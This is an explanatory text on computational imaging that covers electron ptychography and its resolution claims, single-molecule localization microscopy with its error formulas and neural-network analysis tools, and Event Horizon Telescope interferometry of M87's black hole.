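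To control it, the researchers used regularization that made the coarse features of different layers more alike. This stabilized the fit but blurred the image in depth. The sharp top and bottom surfaces of the crystal appeared to spread over 3.9 nanometres, or almost eight layers. The spread was 2 nanometres in a simulation that had a perfectly coherent beam in known positions and needed weaker regularization.

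The user doesn't need to know the specimen's thickness in advance. The researchers started with a guess of 30 nanometres and found that the outermost layers came out almost empty. The reconstruction fit the data best at 21 nanometres.

### Fourier ptychography

Fourier ptychography uses the same mathematics but replaces the moving beam with light from different directions. The original version, from 2013, used an ordinary optical microscope with a weak lens (numerical aperture 0.08) and a grid of LEDs under the specimen. The LEDs lit up one at a time, and the camera recorded an ordinary blurred image for each.

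Light that arrives at an angle shifts the specimen's spatial frequencies sideways, so fine detail that would normally miss the lens passes through it. Each image therefore contains a different circular patch of spatial frequencies. A similar loop finds the phases that make the patches agree where they overlap, then joins them. If the most slanted light corresponds to an aperture of 0.4, the combined patch reaches 0.48, six times as far as the lens reaches with light from straight below.

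The final image keeps the wide view of the weak lens. A standard 20× lens resolves details of about 0.8 micrometres, but only across a field about 1.1 millimetres wide, so imaging a larger area in the same detail requires moving the slide and stitching many images together. Fourier ptychography avoids most of that movement and can correct the focus after recording. However, light from the most slanted angles gives very dim images, which need long exposures. Clark and Nellist report that the technique is common in related fields but not yet in transmission electron microscopes.

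### How fine the electron images are

Since the 1990s, ptychography has resolved finer detail in electron microscopes than their lenses allow. In *4D-STEM Ptychography for Electron-Beam-Sensitive Materials*, Li, Zhang and Han (2022) describe how Nellist, Rodenburg and co-workers distinguished columns of silicon atoms 1.36 Å apart with a microscope that could normally resolve only 4.2 Å. Recent experiments resolve much finer detail by using electrons scattered at wide angles.

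An electron beam arrives at the specimen as a cone, and the electrons that pass straight through form a bright disc on the detector. For 200 keV electrons and a cone with a half-angle of 0.021 radians, Clark and Nellist calculate that a conventional bright-field image can resolve details no finer than 1.2 Å. Some forms of ptychography solve the equations without iterating and run almost live on a laptop. The basic versions of these methods reach 0.6 Å. Finer resolution requires the faint signal outside the disc, which new detectors can record alongside the bright centre.

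Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested where the extra detail came from in *Deep sub-Ångstrom imaging of 2D materials with a high dynamic range detector* (2018). They imaged a single sheet of molybdenum disulfide with 80 keV electrons, then repeated the ePIE reconstruction with the outer parts of the patterns removed. With the central disc alone, the image was about as coarse as a conventional one. The atoms became sharper as they included wider angles, up to about three times the radius of the disc. Beyond that, too few electrons arrived to make much difference.

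The full reconstruction reached 0.39 Å, compared with 0.98 Å for conventional imaging at the same dose. Jiang and colleagues took this figure from the finest spacing that produced a spot in the image's Fourier transform. Such a spot proves that the image contains a regular pattern with that spacing, but not that two atoms that far apart can be told apart. They therefore also stacked two sheets with a 6.8-degree twist, which places pairs of atoms at many different distances when seen from above. Pairs 0.85 Å apart were clearly separate. At 0.42 Å, the brightness between the two atoms dipped by only 6%.

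In the 2021 experiment, Chen and colleagues reached the point where the movement of the atoms blurred the image more than the microscope did. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, so even a perfect microscope would show them as smudges. The researchers measured a total blur of 0.28 Å for praseodymium and took the blur from vibration, 0.23 Å, from separate diffraction measurements. Independent blurs add as squares, so the microscope's share was

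√(0.28² − 0.23²) = 0.16 Å

This result is sensitive to small errors because it comes from subtracting two similar numbers. If the vibration blur were 0.21 Å, the microscope's share would be 0.19 Å. For oxygen, two ways of measuring the vibration gave 0.19 and 0.23 Å. Vibration is still the larger source of blur in all these cases except the least favourable oxygen estimate, where vibration and the microscope contribute almost equally. The image also separated pairs of praseodymium columns 0.59 Å apart, a result that doesn't depend on the subtraction.

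Both of those microscopes had an aberration corrector, a complicated set of extra lenses that compensates for flaws in the main one. *Achieving sub-0.5-angstrom–resolution ptychography in an uncorrected electron microscope* (Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a resolution of 0.44 Å without one, on twisted two-dimensional materials in a widely available commercial microscope. Earlier ptychography in uncorrected microscopes of this type had reached only 1 to 5 Å. The paper also shows that lens flaws can help by shaping the beam to use the dose more efficiently. Huang, who led the work, told the Illinois Materials Research Laboratory that corrected and uncorrected microscopes can differ in price by millions of dollars.

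Blackburn and colleagues used a still cheaper, lower-energy instrument, a modified scanning electron microscope. At its settings, a focused beam would have given a resolution of about 7.3 Å. With ptychography, they measured 0.67 Å on gold particles. To measure the resolution, they split the diffraction patterns into two halves, reconstructed an image from each half and compared the two images at each spatial frequency. In this test, called Fourier ring correlation, the resolution is the finest spacing at which the agreement between the images still exceeds a chosen threshold. The test can miss an error in the forward model, because the error affects both halves in the same way.

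The 0.67 Å figure also needs care because this microscope's beam formed such a narrow cone that many of the waves scattered by the gold landed on separate parts of the detector. The phase difference between waves can't be measured unless they overlap. Blackburn and colleagues suggest that the carbon film under the gold scattered some waves into the gaps, linking the separated waves, but say confirming this would need more simulations. The two halves also agreed poorly at spatial frequencies between those of the gold lattice. The researchers attribute this partly to carbon atoms moving under the beam. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the microscope can resolve fine lattice spacings in gold than that it can resolve equally fine detail in any specimen.

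A builder can use very different settings for the same method. The first column describes a scan of stacked sheets of tungsten disulfide and molybdenum diselenide.

| | Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Blackburn and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen | One or two atomic sheets | Crystal, 21 nm thick | Gold particles on carbon film |
| Beam energy | 80 keV | 300 keV | 20 keV |
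| Half-angle of the beam | 21.4 milliradians | 21.4 milliradians | 7.2 milliradians |
| Distance out of focus | 55 nm | 20 nm | 390 nm |
| Step | 2.36 Å | 0.41 Å | 5 Å on average |
| Patterns | 128 × 128 | 128 × 128 | 90 × 90 |
| Exposure per pattern | 1 ms | 1 ms | 5 ms |
| Dose per square ångström | 16,000 | 1,200,000 | 106,000 |
| Reported resolution | 0.69 Å | 0.16 Å (praseodymium) | 0.67 Å |

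### Specimens that remain difficult

Multislice ptychography usually fails on dense solids more than about 20 or 30 nanometres thick, and thinning them can change the structure that the user wants to study. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *Imaging thick objects with deep-sub-angstrom resolution and deep-sub-picometer precision* that part of the problem comes from lens flaws that vary slightly as the beam moves. A standard reconstruction treats the beam's shape as constant, so the variation makes atoms look misshapen in the image.

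Yang and colleagues let the beam change with position, but described it with a few lens errors instead of thousands of independent pixels. They also filtered out electrons that had lost energy in the specimen. With both changes, they reconstructed strontium titanate 60 nanometres thick and silicon 85 nanometres thick. The reconstruction of the 60-nanometre specimen failed when they kept the beam the same at every position. Both specimens were well-ordered crystals, so the results are weaker evidence that the method works on thick materials with no regular structure.

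Proteins are difficult for the opposite reason. They are thin and made of light atoms, so they scatter few electrons to wide angles, and they tolerate only a small dose. Blackburn and colleagues hope low-energy ptychography will eventually help with small proteins, but say their present method cannot produce atomic-resolution images of them. Doing so would probably require combining data from many copies of the same protein.

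A very uniform specimen can also be hard to reconstruct, because the patterns from different positions are almost the same and add little new information. Blackburn and colleagues had to restrict the angles in the computed beam before the loop would converge on a physically sensible answer for gold islands on a few layers of molybdenum disulfide.

### Replacing the loop with a neural network

The loop can be very slow. For the 2021 crystal image, each sweep took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor, and the reconstruction needed up to 100 sweeps, or about three days. Users therefore often don't discover that a specimen was damaged or badly focused until after they have left the microscope.

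*PtyRANNOSAUR* (Loehr, Raja and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that produces an image in a single pass. The network takes 25 patterns from a 5 × 5 grid of neighbouring beam positions and predicts a patch of the specimen 3 Å wide. A separate program joins the overlapping patches. The researchers trained each version on 6.4 million simulated patterns, 400 from each of about 16,000 known materials. The simulations included multiple scattering and partial coherence. Training took about 64 hours on one processor, but a user has to do it only once for each range of microscope settings.

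On real data from four specimens, the network took about 5 seconds, plus 20 seconds for optional position correction. A standard iterative program ran for 30 minutes on the same processor, so the network was about 360 times faster, or 72 times faster with position correction. The two methods produced similar images, including at boundaries between crystals and amorphous regions.

Loehr and colleagues tested the network on 2,950 simulated materials that were not in its training data. They scored each image as 1 minus its structural similarity to the ground truth, so a perfect image scores 0. The median score was 0.020, and they judged images scoring up to about 0.05 to be good. In a typical weaker result, the network mostly separated columns of atoms 0.4 Å apart but not those 0.2 Å apart. It recovered little more than the coarse structure of the worst 5%, which tended to be complex or tilted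 crystals.

In twisted molybdenum disulfide, the network clearly separated two atomic columns 0.4 Å apart that the iterative program barely resolved. The network may not be more accurate, though, because its training on millions of examples lets it render atoms sharply even when the data are less clear. The iterative program also ran for a fixed time with standard settings, and might have done better with a longer or better-tuned run.

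The network can go wrong when the microscope's settings fall outside its training range. One version, trained with the beam focused about 5 nanometres above the specimen, worked well over a range of about 8 nanometres. In a simulation of a calcium and platinum crystal with the focus 13 nanometres above it, the network smeared the atoms and added false peaks at symmetrical places in the lattice. These hallucinated peaks are hard to spot because real atoms could plausibly sit there.

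Loehr and colleagues recommend checking the network's images against other methods. They also suggest using its output as the first guess for an iterative reconstruction, which would compare that guess with the measured patterns. The network's single pass doesn't include this comparison.

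## Building an image from the positions of single molecules

Ptychography recovers detail from waves that a lens would miss. Single-molecule localization microscopy instead uses the blurred spots that the lens produces, imaging nearby molecules at different times so that their spots don't overlap. Each spot is about 300 nanometres wide, but a computer can find the centre of an isolated one to within a few nanometres.

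The method began to spread quickly in 2006, when several teams independently found ways to make closely packed molecules light up at different times. A typical recording now captures about a million molecules over 1,000 to 100,000 frames, according to *Deep Learning for Localization Microscopy in 2D and 3D* (Goldenberg, Xiao and Shechtman, 2026).

### Making the molecules take turns

PALM relies on fluorescent proteins that stay dark until violet light activates them. In Betzig's *Imaging Intracellular Fluorescent Proteins at Nanometer Resolution* (2006), cells produced one of these proteins attached to the protein under study. A brief violet pulse activated a sparse, random subset. A second laser made those molecules glow until they bleached, or went dark permanently, and the next violet pulse activated another subset. FPALM, which Hess, Girirajan and Mason introduced in *Ultra-High Resolution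 Imaging by Fluorescence Photoactivation Localization Microscopy* (2006), works in almost the same way.

STORM uses dyes that can switch off and on again. Rust, Bates and Zhuang (2006), in *Stochastic optical reconstruction microscopy (STORM) provides sub-diffraction-limit image resolution*, placed two dyes side by side. Red light made one of them glow and then switched it to a dark state, and green light switched it back on, aided by the neighbouring dye. Each pair went through hundreds of cycles before it bleached.

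DNA-PAINT needs no switching dye. The user attaches a short strand of DNA to the target and adds matching strands that carry a dye. These drift through the liquid and bind briefly to the target. A bound strand stays still long enough to form a spot, while the free ones add only a dim background. Bleaching matters little because fresh strands keep arriving. The first version, in *Single-molecule kinetics and super-resolution microscopy by fluorescence imaging of transient binding* (2010), resolved details finer than 30 nanometres on folded DNA. Jungmann, Avendano and colleagues (2014), in *Multiplexed 3D Cellular Super-Resolution Imaging with DNA-PAINT and Exchange-PAINT*, separated two lines 16 nanometres apart, using 15,000 frames recorded over 50 minutes. They also imaged ten kinds of target with a single dye by washing out each set of strands and adding another with a different sequence.

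### From spots to a map

Whatever makes the molecules blink, the rest of the procedure is much the same:

1. Switch on a few molecules and record a frame.
2. Find the spots and fit the centre of each.
3. Repeat for thousands of frames.
4. Subtract the drift of the microscope from the positions.
5. Plot all the positions together.

The fit in step 2 uses a small forward model. For a molecule that sends N photons to the camera, the expected count in pixel k is roughly

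μ_k = N · a²/(2πs²) · exp(−d_k²/(2s²)) + B

Here a is the width of a pixel at the specimen, s is the standard deviation of the blurred spot, d_k is the distance from the molecule to the centre of the pixel, and B is the number of background photons per pixel. If the molecule contributes 1,000 photons, a is 100 nanometres and s is 130 nanometres, the brightest pixel collects roughly 90 of those photons. The computer adjusts the molecule's position and brightness to fit the recorded counts.

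Drift matters because a recording can last for hours. If the stage drifts by 1 nanometre a minute, a 50-minute recording smears every molecule over 50 nanometres. Users often add fixed markers, such as the gold particles in Jungmann and colleagues' cells, and subtract the markers' movement from every position, but this never removes all the drift. Rust and colleagues collected about 3,000 photons each time a dye switched on, which should have given an error of 4 nanometres, but they measured 8 after correcting for drift. Independent errors add as squares, so other sources contributed √(8² − 4²), or about 7 nanometres, which the researchers attributed mainly to leftover drift.

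In step 5, Betzig's team drew each molecule as a blur as wide as the uncertainty in its position. The map's brightness at each point shows how likely a molecule is to be there. A user can make the map sharper by plotting only the brightest molecules, which have the smallest uncertainties, but this leaves fewer points to show the structure.

### How precisely a computer can find a centre

Each photon lands at random around the molecule's true position, with a standard deviation of s. Averaging N photons reduces the error to s/√N, or 4.1 nanometres for 1,000 photons and a spot width of 130 nanometres. The pixels add some error because the camera doesn't record where in a pixel a photon landed, and the background adds more. Thompson, Larson and Webb (2002), in *Precise nanometer localization analysis for individual fluorescent probes*, combined the three effects in a formula that all three 2006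 methods drew on:

σ² = s²/N + a²/(12N) + 8πs⁴b²/(a²N²)

Here b is the background noise per pixel. Photons arrive at random, so a noise of 2 photons corresponds to an average background B of 4 photons. With the same spot, pixels and photon count as before, the three terms are 16.9, 0.8 and 2.9 square nanometres. They add up to 20.6, so σ is about 4.5 nanometres.

Most of that error comes from the limited number of photons. But if the molecule sends only 250 photons, the background term grows sixteenfold and the error rises to 10.8 nanometres. Larger pixels increase the second term but reduce the third, because they spread the molecule's light over fewer noisy readings. Thompson and colleagues recommend pixels about as wide as s in most cases.

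Their formula underestimates the error. It describes a least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of (n_k − μ_k)² over the pixels, where n_k is the recorded count. This treats every pixel as equally reliable, although bright pixels are noisier than dim ones. In *Optimized localization analysis for single-molecule tracking and super-resolution microscopy*, Mortensen, Churchman and colleagues (2010) showed that without background the variance is 16/9 of the predicted value, so the error is a third larger. The correction explained why Thompson and colleagues' own simulations had given errors about 30% above their prediction.

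A maximum-likelihood fit does better. It looks for the position and brightness that make the recorded counts most probable, by maximizing

Σ (n_k log μ_k − μ_k)

This gives each pixel its proper weight, and its error comes very close to the Cramér–Rao bound. Rieger and Stallinga (2014), in *The Lateral and Axial Localization Uncertainty in Super-Resolution Light Microscopy*, give short formulas for both fits. With s_a² = s² + a²/12 and τ = 2πBs_a²/(Na²), which is roughly the background divided by the peak brightness of the spot, they are

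Least squares: σ² = (s_a²/N) · (16/9 + 4τ)

Maximum likelihood: σ² = (s_a²/N) · (1 + 4τ + √(2τ/(1 + 4τ)))

The table applies all three formulas to the 1,000-photon molecule.

| | Error with 4 background photons per pixel | Error with 50 background photons per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues' formula | 4.5 nm | 7.3 nm |
| Least squares, corrected | 5.9 nm | 8.4 nm |
| Maximum likelihood | 5.1 nm | 8.2 nm |

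The original 4.5 nanometres is therefore better than any unbiased algorithm could achieve. The table also shows that maximum likelihood is worth using when the background is low. When the background is high, every pixel is about equally noisy, and a simple least-squares fit loses only 2 or 3%.

Weighting each pixel in a least-squares fit by one over its recorded count can be worse than using no weights. A pixel with an expected count of 4 that happens to record 1 gets four times its proper weight. In Mortensen and colleagues' measurements on fluorescent beads, weighted least squares had 1.7 times the variance of maximum likelihood, while unweighted least squares had 1.5 times. Maximum likelihood is slower and can fail from a poor starting guess, so users often run a quick least-squares fit first and start from its result.

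### Checking the formula against a real microscope

The formulas assume a stable microscope and a camera that counts photons accurately. Many laboratories have used cameras that multiply each electron before reading it out. This multiplication is random and doubles the variance, which would raise the 5.1 nanometres to 7.2.

In *Single-molecule localization microscopy error is sensor dependent and larger than theory predicts*, Brenlla, Deen and Annibale (2025) measured the real localization error without relying on a formula. They fixed fluorescent beads to glass, recorded 1,000 frames and calculated the distance between each pair of beads in every frame. Drift moves both beads together, so it hardly affects the distance. The distance should scatter by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the predicted errors of the two beads.

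The measured scatter was about 1.1 times the prediction on a modern scientific CMOS camera, which doesn't multiply electrons. It was 1.5 times on a newer multiplying camera and 2.4 times on an older one. Multiplication noise can't fully explain the excess, because the older camera's ratio was still 1.9 with multiplication switched off. A more realistic model of the spot, calibrated on the microscope, didn't eliminate the excess either. For the 1,000-photon molecule, these ratios would increase the predicted scatter of 5.1 nanometres to between 5.6 and 12 nanometres.

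Rieger and Stallinga had found much better agreement. In their test, successive positions of the same dye molecules in a cell scattered only about 3% more than predicted. But the test covered only the few consecutive frames in which each molecule stayed lit, so slower disturbances had little time to appear. A builder can correct the predicted errors for a particular microscope by repeating the bead measurement and multiplying them all by the resulting ratio. The measurement needs only a standard sample and free software.

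### Why precision is not resolution

The detail in a map depends on the spacing between the molecules as well as on how accurately each one is located. If the dots along a line are 100 nanometres apart, the map can't show the line's shape between them, even if each position is known to 5 nanometres.

An image needs at least two samples per repeat to show a pattern that repeats every 20 nanometres, so it needs a label about every 10 nanometres. On a flat surface, that spacing requires 100 × 100, or 10,000, labels per square micrometre. If one molecule per square micrometre lights up in each frame, the recording needs at least 10,000 frames, which take about 17 minutes at ten frames a second. Betzig's team needed between half a second and a second per frame and recorded for 2 to 12 hours.

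"At least" is important because the microscope can't control which molecules light up. In DNA-PAINT, for example, strands bind repeatedly to the same sites. After 10,000 random bindings to 10,000 sites, about 37% of the sites would still be missing from the map, and reducing that to 5% takes about 30,000 bindings. Labels also tend to attach at random. If they are spaced 10 nanometres apart on average along a thin filament, about 14% of the gaps between neighbouring labels are longer than 20 nanometres, so an intact filament can look broken.

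Hess and colleagues set a much stricter target of about 100 molecules in every patch the size of the finest detail. A label every 10 nanometres would put only four in a patch 20 nanometres across. For an image 10 micrometres wide with a tenth of its area labelled, they calculated that 20-nanometre detail would require 2.5 million molecules and about 300,000 frames, or more than nine hours if nothing moved. Because the two targets differ by a factor of 25, a claim of 20-nanometre resolution means little without both the density of the plotted molecules and the precision of their positions.

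### Trading speed against crowding

The obvious way to save time is to let more molecules glow in each frame. The chance that a given molecule has another lit molecule within a distance d is 1 − e^(−πρd²), where ρ is the number of lit molecules per unit area. For a distance of 300 nanometres, about the width of a spot, the numbers rise quickly:

| Lit molecules per square micrometre | Share with a neighbour within 300 nm | Frames for 10,000 molecules per square micrometre |
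|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 25% | 10,000 |
| 6 | 82% | 1,700 |

A program designed for isolated spots must discard overlapping ones or risk placing them wrongly. Other programs fit several molecules at once, but they slow down sharply as frames get more crowded, and users have to tune them for each recording.

Daniel Sage and colleagues organized public challenges in 2013 and 2016 to find out which programs could be trusted. They tested the programs on simulated recordings of molecules at known positions. The second challenge compared 36 programs and included both flat and three-dimensional images. One of the scores divides the number of correct detections by the sum of correct detections, missed molecules and false detections. A program that finds 90 of 100 molecules and reports 20 that don't exist scores 90/120, or 75%. They scored position errors separately, because a program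 can look very precise by reporting only the easiest spots. The results apply to the simulated conditions, and the ranking may differ on images from a real microscope with an unusual blur or background.

Simulated recordings also made it easy to train neural networks because, as Goldenberg and colleagues explain, a frame is just blurred spots plus noise, and physicists can model both accurately. Deep-STORM, the first such network, came from Shechtman's laboratory in 2018. It turned crowded frames directly into a sharp image at about 20,000 molecules a second, 10 to 1,000 times faster than the leading programs of the time. It worked at up to about six molecules per square micrometre. *Development of Deep-Learning-Based Single-Molecule Localization Image Analysis* (2022) reports that the best conventional programs could handle a similar density, so the network's main advantage was speed.

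### DECODE finds molecules, and ANNA-PALM predicts structure

DECODE, from 2021, produces a list of molecules instead of an image, with an estimated position and uncertainty for each. It uses neighbouring frames to help decide whether a molecule is there. Its developers reported that it beat every other entry on all 12 data sets of Sage's public benchmark.

Using the network takes three steps, which *In-depth single molecule localization microscopy using adaptive optics* (2025) describes for cells grown in three dimensions. The researchers first recorded 45 sample spots across the field of view to measure the microscope's blur. They then simulated crowded frames with that blur and trained the network on them. Finally, they ran the network on the real recording. An error in the measured blur therefore carries over into the training. In a wide image the blur changes from the centre to the edges,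 so some newer networks also receive the coordinates of each spot. Goldenberg and colleagues report that this improved precision by 36% sideways and 30% in depth in simulations of one such network.

Measuring depth requires a small change to the optics. A cylindrical lens stretches the spot one way when the molecule is above the focus and the other way when it is below, so its shape indicates the molecule's height. Other optical elements produce more elaborate spots that work over a greater depth but overlap more easily. DeepSTORM3D, from 2020, optimized the spot's shape and the network together, which produced a more compact spot than human designers had. It resolved about 40 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, across a layer 4 micrometres thick.

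The 2026 review *Machine Learning in Single-Molecule Tracking Analysis of Superresolution Optical Microscopy Data* credits networks with removing the bias that users introduce when they choose settings by hand. However, someone still has to choose the density, brightness and background of the simulated training frames. AutoDS, a 2025 program, automates part of that choice by measuring the conditions in each area of a recording and picking the best match from a library of trained networks.

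In 2018, Ouyang and colleagues published ANNA-PALM, a neural network that predicts a full map of molecule positions from a sparse one. They trained it on pairs of images of the same kind of structure, one made from a few frames and the other from a full recording. They reported good images of microtubules (the thin tubes that stiffen a cell), nuclear pores and mitochondria from up to 100 times fewer frames.

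DECODE can misplace or invent a molecule, but it works from light that the camera recorded. ANNA-PALM also draws structure where no molecule has yet lit up, based on its prior. Suppose a map of a microtubule has a 200-nanometre gap. Too few molecules may have lit up so far, or the microtubule may be broken. A network trained on thousands of unbroken microtubules will tend to close the gap either way. ANNA-PALM is therefore useful for quickly finding interesting cells, which a user can then record in full, but it is a poor choice for studying breaks or unfamiliar structures. DBlink, a 2023 network that produces videos from blinking molecules, needs similar caution because it fills in the structure between sightings.

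### False structure

A program that mistakes two overlapping spots for one will usually place the molecule between them, so a false third line can appear between two parallel filaments 200 nanometres apart. Rejecting spots of the wrong width catches some of these mistakes. A better test is to record the specimen again with fewer molecules lit per frame, because a false line should fade and a real one should remain.

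Repeated blinking produces false clusters. Rust and colleagues located the same dye in 20 successive cycles, and the positions formed a cloud about 18 nanometres wide. On a map of a cell, this cloud could pass for a cluster of 20 proteins. Programs usually merge nearby positions in consecutive frames into one. Rieger and Stallinga, for example, merged positions closer together than three times their combined uncertainty. Merging consecutive frames doesn't help when a molecule stays dark for a while and then returns. Merging over longer gaps removes more false clusters, but it also starts to combine real neighbours. Anyone who claims that proteins cluster therefore needs to know how often a single label blinks, preferably by measuring isolated labels under the same conditions.

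Missing labels cause the opposite error. Jungmann and colleagues expect a long enough DNA-PAINT recording to show nearly every accessible docking strand, but some of the proteins may never have received one. If each protein in a ring of eight has a 60% chance of carrying a working label, fewer than 2% of the rings will look complete. Labels can also make structures look wider. Microtubules are about 25 nanometres wide but appeared to be about 46 in Jungmann and colleagues' images, largely because the antibodies that carried the DNA stuck out on both sides.

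Betzig's team checked their maps against electron microscope images of the same mitochondria. The edges matched closely, and the labelled protein extended up to, but not into, the outer membrane, which is about 20 nanometres thick. PALM plotted more than 5,500 molecules in an area where gold labels for electron microscopy would typically have marked about 20.

Most users have no such second image, but they can record an ordinary blurred one. SQUIRREL, a program that Culley, Henriques and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this blurred image to check the sharp map. It blurs the sharp map until it matches the ordinary image as well as possible, then subtracts one from the other to produce an error map, which highlights places where the sharp map is too bright or too dim. The error map can reveal a missing filament or a bright patch caused by merged spots. *NanoJ* (2019), by Laine, Tosheva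 and colleagues, describes a free toolbox that includes SQUIRREL.

SQUIRREL can't check the finest details, because blurring removes them. For example, suppose a single line and a pair of lines 20 nanometres apart have the same total brightness. If the microscope's blur has a standard deviation of 130 nanometres, the blurred pair has a standard deviation of √(130² + 10²), or 130.4. The two images differ in width by 0.3%, which noise would easily hide. A clean error map therefore rules out large mistakes but is weak evidence about detail far below the diffraction limit, for which users need half-data tests and reference structures. The map may also highlight harmless differences. If one label shines more brightly than another in the ordinary image but blinks equally often, the blurred reconstruction won't match the ordinary image even though every position is right.

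### Reaching the ångström scale

Repeated sightings of one molecule make counting harder, but averaging their positions locates the molecule more precisely than any single sighting. When two molecules are so close that their clouds of sightings overlap, it is hard to know which sightings belong together. Reinhardt and colleagues solved this problem in *Ångström-resolution fluorescence microscopy* (2023) with a method called resolution enhancement by sequential imaging (RESI).

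RESI gives neighbouring molecules different DNA sequences at random and images one sequence at a time, as in Exchange-PAINT. Within a single round, the labelled molecules are usually far enough apart for their clouds to be separate. The computer averages the K positions in each cloud, which reduces the error to

σ_RESI = σ/√K

If each sighting has an error of 4 nanometres, averaging 100 of them reduces the error to 0.4 nanometres, or 4 ångströms, which is smaller than the dye. The researchers did this on a simple inverted fluorescence microscope at room temperature, with commercially available labels.

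If the stage shifts between rounds and the drift correction misses it, averaging can't remove the resulting error. Averaging also locates the DNA strand rather than the protein it marks, so the label has to be small and free to rotate around its attachment point.

Laboratories have since applied RESI to biological questions. *Ångström-resolution imaging of cell-surface glycans* (2025) compared methods on the sugars that coat the cells lining human blood vessels. STORM located the labels to within about 10 nanometres and gave a resolution of about 25 nanometres, which is ten times better than an ordinary image but too coarse to separate individual sugars. RESI could show them at the molecular scale. *Super-resolution imaging in whole cells and tissues via DNA-PAINT* (2025) moved DNA-PAINT to a spinning-disk confocal microscope, which can image deeper inside a specimen. Single sightings had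 errors of 3.3 to 4.0 nanometres for three structures in a cell. The researchers also used RESI to image pairs of proteins in the nuclear pore.

*Resolving the structural basis of therapeutic antibody function in cancer immunotherapy* (2025) used RESI to see how antibody drugs arrange CD20, a receptor on the cells they attack. The researchers attached small labels to both the receptors and the antibodies, using four DNA sequences for each. With four equally common sequences, two neighbouring receptors have a one-in-four chance of carrying the same one. If they do and are too close for ordinary DNA-PAINT to separate, their clouds merge and the computer reports one receptor between them. More sequences make this less likely, but each one adds a round of imaging.

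## Making an image of a black hole from a few radio telescopes

Microscopists can usually get more data by scanning more positions or recording more frames, but astronomers can't label, light or move a black hole, and they have only as many viewpoints as there are suitable telescopes. In April 2017, seven radio telescopes at five sites, in Chile, Hawaii, Arizona, Mexico and Spain, observed the centre of the galaxy M87 on four days. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019), in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, computed images from these recordings. They show a bright ring about 40 microarcseconds (µas, millionths of an arcsecond) across, roughly the size a doughnut on the Moon would appear from Earth.

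Five sites leave most spatial frequencies unmeasured, so the image depends heavily on priors. Two later studies with very different priors also found a ring, but a group of Japanese researchers has argued since 2022 that the ring comes from the gaps in the data and the settings of the software.

### What a pair of telescopes measures

Each telescope records the incoming radio wave with its own receiver, clock and data recorder. A computer later lines up the recordings from two sites, multiplies them together and averages the product. Suppose a point of light lies at a small angle θ (in radians) from the centre of the target. Its wave has to travel an extra distance bθ to reach one of the telescopes, where b is their separation as seen from the source. If that distance is a whole number of wavelengths, the recordings are in step. Half a wavelength more puts them in opposition. The pair therefore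 adds up the brightness of the sky through a pattern of stripes spaced λ/b apart. Astronomers call the result a visibility:

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

I(x, y) is the brightness of the sky at the point (x, y), and u and v are the east–west and north–south separations of the telescopes, measured in wavelengths. The formula is the two-dimensional version of the one for an MRI scanner.

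The longest separation, between Hawaii and Spain, was about 10,700 kilometres as seen from M87. At a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, it gives stripes

0.0013 m / 10,700,000 m = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians

apart, which is 25 µas. As the Earth turns, the separation between two telescopes changes in length and direction as seen from M87, so each pair traces part of an ellipse in u and v and measures a series of spatial frequencies. The telescopes observed M87 in scans of 4 to 7 minutes. They completed 25 scans on 6 April and 22 on 11 April, but only 7 on 10 April, which therefore has the poorest coverage.

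The array also has a wide gap in its coverage at coarse spacings. The two telescopes in Chile stand 2.6 kilometres apart and measure stripes about 0.1 arcseconds wide. The next-shortest separation, between Arizona and Mexico, gives stripes of 139 to 166 µas, some 600 times finer. The array can barely detect anything that is smooth on scales in between. M87's long jet of gas is one such structure, though other radio telescopes detect it clearly at longer wavelengths.

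Whether 25 µas is fine enough depends on the black hole. Light that passes too close to it falls in, so against the glow of the surrounding gas it should look like a dark disc, or shadow, with a bright rim. For a black hole that doesn't rotate, the angular diameter of the shadow is

2 × 3√3 × GM/(c²D)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass, c the speed of light and D the distance. For 6.5 billion solar masses, GM/c² is 9.6 billion kilometres, which makes the shadow about 100 billion kilometres wide. At M87's distance of 16.8 megaparsecs (55 million light-years), that is 40 µas. The mass in this sum isn't an independent prediction, because the collaboration derived it from the ring. But earlier measurements of the motions of stars had given 6.6 billion, which leads to nearly the same diameter. Measurements of moving gas had given only 3.5 billion, or a shadow of about 21 µas, which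 the array would have struggled to resolve.

The readings gave some evidence of the source's shape before anyone computed an image. Their strength fell almost to zero at stripe spacings of about 61 and 25 µas and rose again in between. The signal from a thin, even ring first cancels out when the spacing is 1.3 times the ring's diameter, so the dip at 61 µas implies a ring about 46 µas across. Two equal dots 30 µas apart would first cancel at the same spacing, but only for stripes in some directions. Between the two dips, the measured strengths depended only weakly on direction, which suggests a fairly round source.

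The amount of detail to solve for depends on the field of view, the width of sky the image may cover. At a resolution of 25 µas, a field 128 µas wide holds at most (128/25)², or about 26, independent patches, however many pixels the computer uses. A field 1,000 µas wide would hold 1,600. Choosing a narrow field therefore imposes a strong support prior, an assumption about where the light can come from, which is safe only if nothing bright lies outside the field.

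### Cancelling the errors of each site

If moist air above a telescope lengthens the path of the wave by just 0.65 millimetres, the phase shifts by half a cycle and the bright and dark stripes change places. A dish that is out of focus weakens every reading from its site. Both kinds of error belong to a single telescope, so the measured visibility for telescopes i and j is roughly

V′_ij = g_i g_j* V_ij + noise

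where g_i is the unknown error at telescope i, with a magnitude and a phase. The star reverses the phase.

The closure phase is the sum of the three phases around a triangle of telescopes. Suppose the true phases are 20° for the pair AB, 50° for BC and −30° for CA, which add up to 40°. If the air above A adds 100°, the phase of AB becomes 120°. The same error enters CA with the opposite sign, so CA becomes −130° and the sum is still 40°.

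Closure amplitude does the same for the strengths, with four telescopes:

(A₁₂ × A₃₄) / (A₁₃ × A₂₄)

If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.2 on the top and 0.3 and 0.1 on the bottom, the ratio is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.1) = 4. If poor focus halves every reading from telescope 1, the 0.6 becomes 0.3 and the 0.3 becomes 0.15, and the ratio is still 4.

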